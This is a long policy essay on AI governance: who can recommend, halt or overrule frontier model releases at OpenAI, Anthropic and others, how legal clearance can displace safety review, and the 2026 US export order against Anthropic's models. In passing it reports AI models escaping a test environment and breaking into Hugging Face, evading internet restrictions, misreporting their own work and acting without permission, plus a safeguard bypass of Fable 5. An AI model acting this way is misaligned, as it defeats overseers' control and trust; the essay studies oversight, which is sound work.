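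The legal document is wider in scope than the older Preparedness Framework. It covers a model that contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, whereas the framework's threshold is thousands of deaths. It also includes harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, which OpenAI had removed from the framework. "Watered-down" is a fair description of the duty to stop, but it leaves out these additions.

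The difference matters most during training. Suppose a model reaches the Critical cyber threshold, the Safety Advisory Group finds that no adequate safeguards exist, and the chief executive continues training anyway. He would be breaking the Preparedness Framework, but California's attorney general would have trouble suing for a penalty, because the promise to stop does not appear in the framework that SB 53 makes binding.

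OpenAI would still face other legal limits. SB 53 bans false statements, so it would be risky for the company to claim falsely that it had stopped. Critics have already accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. The nonprofit's committee might also intervene, and the attorneys general might ask whether the directors had considered only the mission. Other developers have no equivalent of those agreements.

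The legal document gives lawyers a much larger role. OpenAI's legal function oversees updates to the document and decides which are required to keep it "state-of-the-art and adequate for its purpose". The Safety Advisory Group, the general counsel and several other senior people may propose changes. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", a phrase that does not clearly require either body to approve them. OpenAI must publish the changes and its reasons for them within 30 days.

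Lawyers should decide what SB 53 requires. But whether a safeguard is state of the art is a technical question, and whether the whole framework is adequate is partly legal and partly technical. The legal function has to work with "relevant internal stakeholders", so engineers can give their views but have no power over the result. If an engineer proposed adding the duty to stop, the lawyers could correctly answer that the statute does not require it. OpenAI could improve this by letting the Safety Advisory Group decide whether the framework is technically adequate, and by sending any disagreement with the lawyers to the committee in writing.

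### Anthropic and the other developers

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, staff reported on a model's capabilities and safeguards to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final decision together. If they decided to release the model, they had to send their decision and the evidence to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The trust elects some of Anthropic's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company.

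The officer had more power than OpenAI's advisory group because the decision required his approval. The policy did not cover what would happen if he and the chief executive disagreed. The board and the trust had a right to know about the decision, but their agreement was not required. They had more control over the policy itself, since the board had to approve any changes after consulting the trust.

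The officer also made judgement calls about what the policy meant. In 2025 the officer was Jared Kaplan, a physicist and co-founder of Anthropic, so a scientist was interpreting the policy, though one with a large stake in the company. The policy gave lawyers no comparable role. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so these details may have changed.

Anthropic also keeps its legal commitments separate from its safety policy. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded to the statute by writing a second document, which suggests that the incentive to do so comes from the statute rather than from anything peculiar to OpenAI.

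The other developers' frameworks from 2025 gave less detail about who could overrule whom. At Google DeepMind, a corporate governance body had to find the safety case adequate before the general release of a model that had reached a dangerous capability level. At Microsoft, staff made a recommendation, and executive officers or their delegates made the final decision. Meta listed lawyers among the specialists who might take part in a risk assessment, alongside engineers, policy staff and company leaders. xAI planned to appoint a "risk owner" for each main type of risk, but did not say who would settle a disagreement between that person and the chief executive.

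Of these, Google DeepMind's rule comes closest to a veto, because a governance body must find the safety case adequate before release. The rule's strength depends on who sits on that body and who can replace them. A committee of executives responsible for the product might approve a weak safety case that an independent committee would reject.

### What happened to Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was developing. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before. It did not wait for proof that the model was dangerous, and a stop power should not require such proof.

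The Preparedness Framework called for OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would instead slow Astra's development until the safeguards were ready. On 18 August the company disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks on models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called the pause the first time OpenAI had stopped any development over safety concerns.

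OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run. It continued "smaller-scale training and evaluations" to study its models' behaviour and test its safeguards, according to a company statement in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It is unclear how much of that work involved Astra.

Whether OpenAI obeyed its own rule depends on what "halt further development" means. It could mean stopping all work on the model, or only work that would make it more capable. The narrower reading is sensible, because a complete stop would have prevented some experiments engineers needed to design better safeguards. But OpenAI never published an interpretation, and its framework doesn't assign anyone to write one.

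The order in which OpenAI acted is harder to defend. It had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Not For Private Gain point out that OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August without updating it. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra its first Critical model. The campaigners accuse the company of improvising safeguards it should have specified in advance.

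OpenAI could reply that it had specified new safeguards outside the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports, for example, that the company required monitoring of every token (a small unit of text that a model produces) in reinforcement learning on its most capable models. That may satisfy the wording of the rule, but it does not provide the main benefit of a threshold set in advance, which is that nobody can adjust the standard after seeing which model has to meet it.

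None of this shows that the chief executive overruled the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's announcements do not separate the group's finding from his decision, and they give little detail about what the committee did. In August the company said it was rewriting the framework. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes a required safety review between stages of development and says that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. If "may" is deliberate, the group's review has become optional. The rewritten framework should state whether the group's review is optional.

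By then OpenAI had also released a Critical model to outsiders. On 5 November it gave a small group of vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The 2025 framework permits restricted access as a safeguard, but it never set out a Critical standard against which outsiders could compare the release.

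### A warning that did not become a finding

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a supposedly closed test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The events that led to the break-in show a gap lower down in the company. On 27 June, staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. The models crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired the fault and resumed the tests three days later, and the break-in followed.

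Apparently nobody overrode a safety finding, because the warning never became a finding. The Safety Advisory Group can judge only what reaches it, and the public record doesn't show whether anyone told the committee about the earlier problems. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated the model's capabilities.

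The people who received the first warning had more practical power over the outcome than the chief executive. A framework that requires a report before release may miss a danger that appears during testing. OpenAI could require staff to report any suspected escape from a test environment to someone outside the research team. That person would decide whether the test may continue and would inform the committee.

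In September, after another model got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company later described a "real competitive cost", as The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reported. That claim is hard to verify, but pausing several of its best models is stronger evidence of restraint than delaying one product.

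### GPT-6.1 Astra and the Preparedness team

Late in September, OpenAI cancelled the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions. It was less honest about what it had done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. The blogger thezvi quoted the interview and praised the decision in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

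The safety staff's concerns prevailed, but this was an easy case. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A model that misreports its own work is a poor product as well as a hazard. OpenAI also planned to reuse the underlying model for further training, so it did not lose all its investment. The case is little evidence of what would happen if a popular, profitable model had a serious but hidden danger.

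The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team concerns the people who produce the safety findings. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Both accounts could be partly true if OpenAI kept the team's name but moved some of its work elsewhere.

The Preparedness team, even if it still exists, has less legal protection than it did. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from 2023, made the team responsible for doing the technical work and reporting regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. The 2025 version assigns duties to the group but does not require a separate Preparedness team. Management could therefore disband the team without violating the framework. That would not overrule any finding, but it could leave the group with less evidence for its next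 one. OpenAI should at least have to tell the committee before it reorganises the staff whose tests the group relies on.

When OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). When Anthropic later postponed its next round of training, it said the decision was independent of any safety incident, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported. If so, the delay shows that Anthropic's leaders were willing to wait, but it does not show that anyone in the company could have required them to.

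### Who holds each power

The table lists the powers in each document. "None stated" means the document gives no specific power or duty, although a company's board usually has general authority over its executives.

| Developer and document | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | The board | The Safety and Security Committee has access to the process; the public gets results for major releases |
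| OpenAI, agreements with the attorneys general (October 2025) | None stated | Safety and Security Committee, on requiring mitigations or halting a release | None stated | The attorneys general meet OpenAI's leaders regularly |
| OpenAI, updates to the Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Safety Advisory Group, general counsel and other senior staff | Legal function, on which updates are required | None stated | The committee and the Irish board, for material updates; the public within 30 days |
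| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | Staff who assess capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None stated | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, before release |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | Staff who prepare the safety case | A corporate governance body | None stated | Government authorities, as an aim, if a serious public risk remains |
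| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers or their delegates | None stated, though the board has oversight | The public, through documentation at release |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Specialists from several departments | Company leaders | None stated | None stated |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Risk owners | None stated | None stated | Law enforcement, about an imminent threat |

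## Legal clearance used in place of a safety review

If an AI company's general counsel clears an update for release before anyone has tested it, the chief executive has no safety finding to overrule and can truthfully tell the launch meeting that the lawyers have approved it.

Lawyers can correctly conclude that a company has no legal duty to review a model update, but the update may still have a serious flaw. If one update in ten has a serious flaw and a review catches eight flaws out of ten, a company that releases 100 updates without review will release about ten flawed ones instead of two.

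Legal clearance can still end a safety review. Testing takes staff and delays the launch, and sometimes it stays on the schedule only because it is required. "Legal has cleared it" also sounds like approval to people who haven't read the legal advice.

Some clearances are useful, because no company can review every change. A lawyer who confirms that the rule does not cover a new button colour saves time. A clearance becomes a problem when nobody with technical knowledge has judged the change too small to matter.

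Legal clearance can take the place of a safety review in several ways. Someone may report a clearance that the lawyers never gave, or a company may read its own rule narrowly. Lawyers may control what researchers write down, or they may learn of a hazard through lawsuits without making sure the company deals with it.

### A disputed clearance at OpenAI

In 2023 OpenAI ran a deployment safety board with Microsoft, a major investor, to review new models before release. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, described a dispute about one of those reviews in a video deposition played in court in *Musk v. Altman* on 6 May 2026. She said Sam Altman had told her that the legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go to the board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati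 tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. She testified that what he told her and what Altman told her "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) leaves out both her check with Kwon and the board's review, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the model had received no scrutiny.

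Peters does not name the model. Windows Central, relaying an earlier *Wall Street Journal* investigation, identified it as GPT-4 Turbo and said OpenAI's lead counsel had disputed the claim about legal advice. The *Journal*'s account drew on screenshots that apparently came from Murati's Slack messages, so it is not independent of her testimony.

Altman rejected the general charge of dishonesty. He told the court he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he had misled people in business, Altman replied "I do not think so" (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*). Tech Brew reported that Altman's lawyers also filed a brief objecting to Molo's questioning. Press accounts of the cross-examination, such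 as Futurism's *Sam Altman Faces Nightmare Questions in Cross-Examination*, do not record a specific answer about the clearance.

The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict does not settle the matter either, because the case was about OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company.

Murati testified under oath about a check that Kwon could contradict. She now runs a competing AI company, which gives her an interest in the outcome, but she also said she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She is probably right that the lawyers had not given the clearance, since OpenAI's own counsel reportedly also disputed that they had. If Altman did say otherwise, his reason is less clear, but he might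 have mistaken a lawyer's casual remark for a ruling.

A written opinion, sent by the lawyer directly to the safety board, would have removed most of this uncertainty by showing who had answered which question and on what facts. The board should also have had the right to continue its review until the opinion arrived, so that no one could cancel the review based on a second-hand report of legal advice.

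Murati got much the same protection by asking Kwon directly. But she was a senior executive who could question the company's top lawyer and send the model to the board regardless of his answer. An engineer several levels down might have believed the message.

Directors also had trouble checking claims about the board. According to the *Journal*, Altman told them that the board had approved three additions to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, then a director, found that it had approved only one. She could have checked this in minutes if directors had been able to read a register of approvals.

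### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and carries out tasks on a computer. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having High cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI applied the label as a precaution, writing in the system card, a safety report released with the model, that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached the High threshold.

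The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own framework. The group argued that the High label required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The company interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI had tried to clarify this in the system card.

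The Midas Project's reading would require the safeguards for a model with High cyber capability and no long-range autonomy, while OpenAI's would not. OpenAI's reading has a sensible rationale, since a model that cannot work alone for long has less chance to carry out a harmful plan before someone notices.

Even under that reading, someone still has to establish that this particular model lacks long-range autonomy, which is a technical question. OpenAI's system card describes GPT-5.3-Codex as able to take on "long-running tasks" involving research and complex execution. This doesn't prove that the model has long-range autonomy, since a person can steer it while it works, but it is a reason for outsiders to expect test results before they accept that the safeguards were unnecessary. OpenAI had assumed the worse case for cyber capability when its evidence was inconclusive, and it should have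 done the same for autonomy unless its tests there were better.

California's attorney general has apparently not announced a finding or published a view on the wording, though a prosecutor may investigate without saying so. In September, Not For Private Gain still said only that "some have claimed" a violation. It is unclear whether the complaint influenced OpenAI's decision to publish a separate framework for SB 53 in May.

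OpenAI deserves some credit for putting its interpretation in a public document, where the Midas Project could find it and object. By contrast, the nuclear regulator blacked out its reading of "safety-related" in the BWRX-300 case. But OpenAI published the clarification with the model, when the interpretation could no longer affect the decision to release. It is also unclear whether lawyers or engineers chose the interpretation.

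A dated public log of interpretations would have exposed the problem earlier. Before the final tests, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would record how it read any disputed phrase and which safeguards that reading removed. If the reading depended on a fact about the model, such as its lack of autonomy, the group would have to publish the evidence for that fact at release. An honest company might still choose the narrower reading, but it would do so before knowing whether that reading made the launch easier.

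### Meta's research on young users

Lawyers can also affect a safety judgement before any rule applies, by limiting the evidence that researchers collect. In September 2025 the *Washington Post* reported allegations of this by current and former employees of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and sells virtual-reality headsets. The employees had given documents to Congress, and two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee that month.

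They alleged that Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on harm to young people in virtual reality. In one disputed episode, a teenager told researchers interviewing his family in Germany that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under 10. Sattizahn said his manager ordered the team to delete the recording and the written record of that claim.

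Meta denied suppressing research and said the employees had combined a few examples to fit a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022. On deletion, it cited privacy laws that require companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

The privacy argument may be correct, in which case the lawyers were right to insist on deletion, but the company still lost evidence of a serious danger. A researcher could often prevent that loss by deleting the recording and any details that identified the family, but keeping a note of what the child had reported. Meta's figure of 180 studies is less helpful, because it does not show how many proposals the lawyers turned down or how many findings they changed.

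In October 2025, a court considered a related question in the District of Columbia's lawsuit against Meta over harm to teenagers. Meta wanted to withhold some communications between its lawyers and researchers under attorney–client privilege, which normally lets a client keep legal advice secret. The privilege does not cover advice that a client uses to further a crime or fraud.

Judge Yvonne Williams of the District's Superior Court applied the exception, citing evidence that lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings to reduce Meta's potential liability. Meta called the exchanges routine and appropriate legal discussions, and said that nobody had deleted or destroyed research findings. The judge was deciding which documents the District could see, not whether Meta had broken the law or harmed anyone.

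The exception protects safety research poorly because it helps only after someone has sued and persuaded a judge that something was seriously wrong. Most legal editing of research will never meet that test, and much of it is reasonable. For example, a lawyer may properly tell a researcher not to call a product "illegal", which is a legal conclusion, or not to claim that it caused an injury when the study shows only a correlation.

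An earlier safeguard would be to record each study, before it begins, in a register the legal department does not control. The researchers' original findings would also go to the company's safety body, and lawyers could attach comments to that copy but not alter it. If lawyers stopped a study, they would have to enter a reason. The safety body could then see the refusals as well as the 180 approvals, and could tell whether a study was stopped because of a privacy problem or because its question was inconvenient.

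### General Motors' ignition switch

A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the key out of the "run" position in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars that General Motors (GM) built in the 2000s. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, about twelve years after one of its engineers had approved the weak ignition switch. A compensation fund later accepted 124 death claims.

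GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. In his 2014 report to the company's board, he attributed much of the delay to the engineers, who had classed the stalls as a matter of customer convenience because they did not realise that turning the key also disabled the airbags. In 2006 the engineer responsible for the switch approved a stronger version but kept the old part number, so colleagues who later compared older and newer cars could not see what had changed.

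GM's in-house lawyers learned of the problem through lawsuits, in regular meetings to decide which crash claims to settle and for how much. By 2011 they had seen enough Cobalt crashes in which the airbags did not inflate to ask for a formal engineering investigation. But the investigation took more than two years, and they did not take the matter to the general counsel, Michael Millikin, whose approval they needed only for settlements above $5 million.

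In April 2013 an expert working for the family of Brooke Melton, who had died in a Cobalt, showed that GM had changed the switch. GM settled the family's lawsuit that September but did not decide to recall the cars until the end of January 2014. Millikin said he first learned of the defect in February.

To settle a claim, the lawyers had to decide what that one claim was worth. They could get this right every time while the other cars stayed on the road. The company's habits also made it harder to connect the claims. Some employees told Valukas that they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the lawyers did not want any.

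Valukas found no evidence that an employee had explicitly traded safety for lower costs, though GM was paying for his investigation. But in a 2015 deal with federal prosecutors that deferred criminal charges, GM agreed to pay $900 million and admitted that it had failed to tell its regulator about a potentially deadly defect.

After the Valukas report, GM dismissed 15 employees, including several lawyers. It had already created the post of vice-president for vehicle safety, and it added product investigators and a programme for employees to report hazards. Millikin told a Senate committee in July 2014 that he would now review every case involving a death or serious injury before GM settled it or took it to trial, paying attention to unresolved engineering questions. A senior lawyer would also advise the new safety vice-president.

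These changes addressed the main fault Valukas found on the legal side, which was that nobody with enough authority heard about the pattern. But the general counsel's review still makes a lawyer responsible for noticing an engineering problem while also defending the company in court. GM could have informed safety engineers more reliably by sending them the facts of every serious-injury claim when it arrived, without the lawyers' opinion of its value. After, say, the third report of uninflated airbags in the same model, the safety vice-president would have to state in writing whether the cars were defective. The lawyers could settle individual claims in the meantime without ending the engineering inquiry.

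AI developers may need a similar rule. People who believe a chatbot has harmed them may complain first to the company's lawyers, who could recognise a pattern before the safety team has seen any of the cases.

### Putting a clearance in writing

Company lawyers have a reasonable objection to writing more down: somebody may later use it against their client. An opinion explaining why a review was unnecessary would be damaging evidence if the product then hurt people. So lawyers might give their advice by telephone instead, leaving the safety body worse off than before.

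Under American law, a company's lawyer can usually send a legal opinion to an internal safety body without losing attorney-client privilege. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that privilege can cover communications between a company's lawyers and employees well below senior management, as long as the purpose is legal advice. Sharing the same opinion with a regulator may lose the privilege. The court also said that privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts, so a company cannot make a test result secret by sending it to its lawyer.

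The company should keep legal advice and safety findings in separate documents. The lawyer gives a confidential opinion on whether the rule requires a review. The safety body writes an ordinary business record of what has changed in the product, which tests nobody has done and what is known about the risk. The company could then show that record to a regulator without revealing legal advice.

At the AI company, the second document might have been three sentences long, stating that the engineers had given the model a little extra training in repairing software, had not tested whether it had become better at exploiting flaws, and had not checked the filter since the training. The chief executive could still have decided to launch, but he would have had to sign that document.

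If a company required both documents for every minor update, staff would soon start copying the previous form. It could require them only when someone proposes to skip a review that would otherwise take place, or when a member of the safety body asks for one. Until both documents arrive, the review should go ahead. An executive could still misstate the lawyer's advice to avoid the review, but the safety body could compare his account with the lawyer's own words.

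## Government power over AI models and the technical bodies that advise it

People in government who can restrict an AI model often work in a different office from those who test it, and they may not have to wait for the testers before acting. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order that led the company to withdraw two models worldwide for more than two weeks. The department has its own AI testing centre, but it is unclear what the centre had concluded.

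### What the testing centre can do

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's main office for testing frontier models. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, and began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. After President Trump told the government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

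Developers give CAISI access to their models under voluntary agreements. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure what a model could do if its safeguards failed.

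Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. Suppose the AI company with the leaking filter gave CAISI its update, and CAISI confirmed that one harmful request in twenty got through. The company could still release the update the next day. CAISI could warn the commerce secretary, who has legal powers of his own, but he could ignore the warning.

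Congress has not written CAISI into law, so an administration can change its leaders and duties as it likes. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

### The order of 12 June

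Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was released to the public with filters meant to block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was released only to about 150 vetted organisations that defend computer systems, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026).

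Within three days, researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) noted that Bessent does not directly oversee AI testing. The White House then asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to check the finding, and the NSA agreed that users could get past the safeguards, eWeek reported.

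At about 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the White House telephoned Anthropic and asked it to disable the models within roughly 90 minutes. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, requiring Anthropic to obtain an export licence before giving either model to any foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

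The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both accounts. David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, claimed that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Anthropic called the problem narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and it said other public models could find them without any bypass.

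Accounts of Anthropic's behavior also differed. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness". A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had given no details in the first call and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

Anthropic later tested eight other models and reported that all of them, including some much weaker ones, could reproduce the only working exploit in Amazon's report. If that is right, keeping Fable 5 offline denied attackers very little. But Anthropic ran those tests itself while its main new product was off the market. Fox Business reported almost the opposite, that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities. Without the NSA's analysis or Amazon's report, outsiders cannot tell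 which account is closer to the truth.

### What CAISI had found

In July a congressional committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls, whether his bureau had analysed the risk itself. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that assessment was the job of another part of the department, CAISI. He also denied that the order was "based on a phone call".

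Kessler's answer suggests that CAISI judged the risk and the bureau acted on its judgement. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the order, and its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly familiar with the technical findings. But in this account CAISI's evaluation made little difference, because the decision came out of a contest for influence among the president's advisers and several business leaders.

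Both accounts could be partly true if CAISI measured the model's abilities and the NSA examined the bypass, but it would still be unclear whether CAISI thought the safeguards were good enough. Lutnick's order was an override if CAISI had reached that conclusion and told him so, but not if CAISI had yet to judge the bypass, because he would have had no finding from his own department's specialists to override. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials told CAISI in June to pause public reports on its model reviews, so the public has little chance of finding out.

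Anthropic says that the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, wrote that the government had reviewed and cleared the model before launch, but "cleared" is an overstatement because CAISI has no power to clear a model under a voluntary agreement.

CAISI's role in what followed was clearer. Its researchers met an Anthropic delegation on 15 June and later tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published that assessment itself, so the claim should carry limited weight. If the report is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards whose weakness was the reason for the order.

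### Reasons and appeals

Anthropic complained that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Lutnick did cite two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Yet the order applied to foreigners from every country, including people with no link to military intelligence.

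The legal question was whether letting someone use a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The user sends a request and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau had advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called the department's likely reading "a considerable stretch". Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the department's authority at least plausible, partly because a model's answers might count as controlled technical information.

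No fact about the bypass could settle that question. The department could have been right about the danger but wrong about the law, or the reverse, and the order gave nobody a good opportunity to test either judgment.

Export rules let companies appeal many of the bureau's decisions to the under secretary who runs it. Kessler held that post at the time, and it is unclear whether he could have heard an appeal against a letter signed by his own superior. Courts also have less power to review these decisions than they had in the emergency contraception case. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, under which Judge Korman reviewed Kathleen Sebelius's reasons. A challenger therefore has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that it weighed the evidence badly.

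Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its statutory authority. It dropped the case once the models were available again, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. Apparently no judge ruled on the argument, so the department could rely on the same reading of its authority next time.

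Kessler told the committee that such a letter does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Skipping their sign-off is defensible in an emergency, as is a British inspector's prohibition notice. But the inspector must state the danger, and the company can appeal to an independent tribunal.

### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of trusted organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were more than 100 of them. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than the other model, so restoring it first makes sense only because its users were vetted. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June.

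By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for these models and future ones. He reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

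A dispute over one fault thus ended with Anthropic making promises about future models. It also promised government testers earlier access, its own staff to work beside them and computing power for their research. These promises are useful and all concern safety, so they do not support the fear that officials will use such powers to extract unrelated favours. But they apply to only one company, and the government obtained them by keeping the company's product off the market. Kessler told Congress that other developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary route.

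### Connecting the testers to the power

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that creating an evaluator and giving someone the authority to act on its findings are separate problems, and that Congress must solve both. Officials who have an evaluator but no such authority end up using laws written for other purposes, while those who have the authority but no credible evaluator may impose a remedy that doesn't fit any validated finding.

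He proposes a new agency built around CAISI. It would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim and could then issue a temporary order. Independent experts would have to confirm the problem, and the agency would have to give its reasons in writing within 30 days or the order would lapse. The remedy would depend on the danger. For a narrow bypass, the agency might require a repair and closer monitoring while the public kept its access. If Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 problem was right, those measures would have been enough.

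The usual objection is that companies would capture such an agency. Rasser replies that the risk is "strictly less" than under the present system, in which one company's private report to a cabinet secretary set off the shutdown. That claim is too confident, because an agency that reviews every major release gives companies far more occasions to lobby than a rare emergency order does. His deadlines and written findings would be useful even without a new agency, since Congress could require them under the existing export power.

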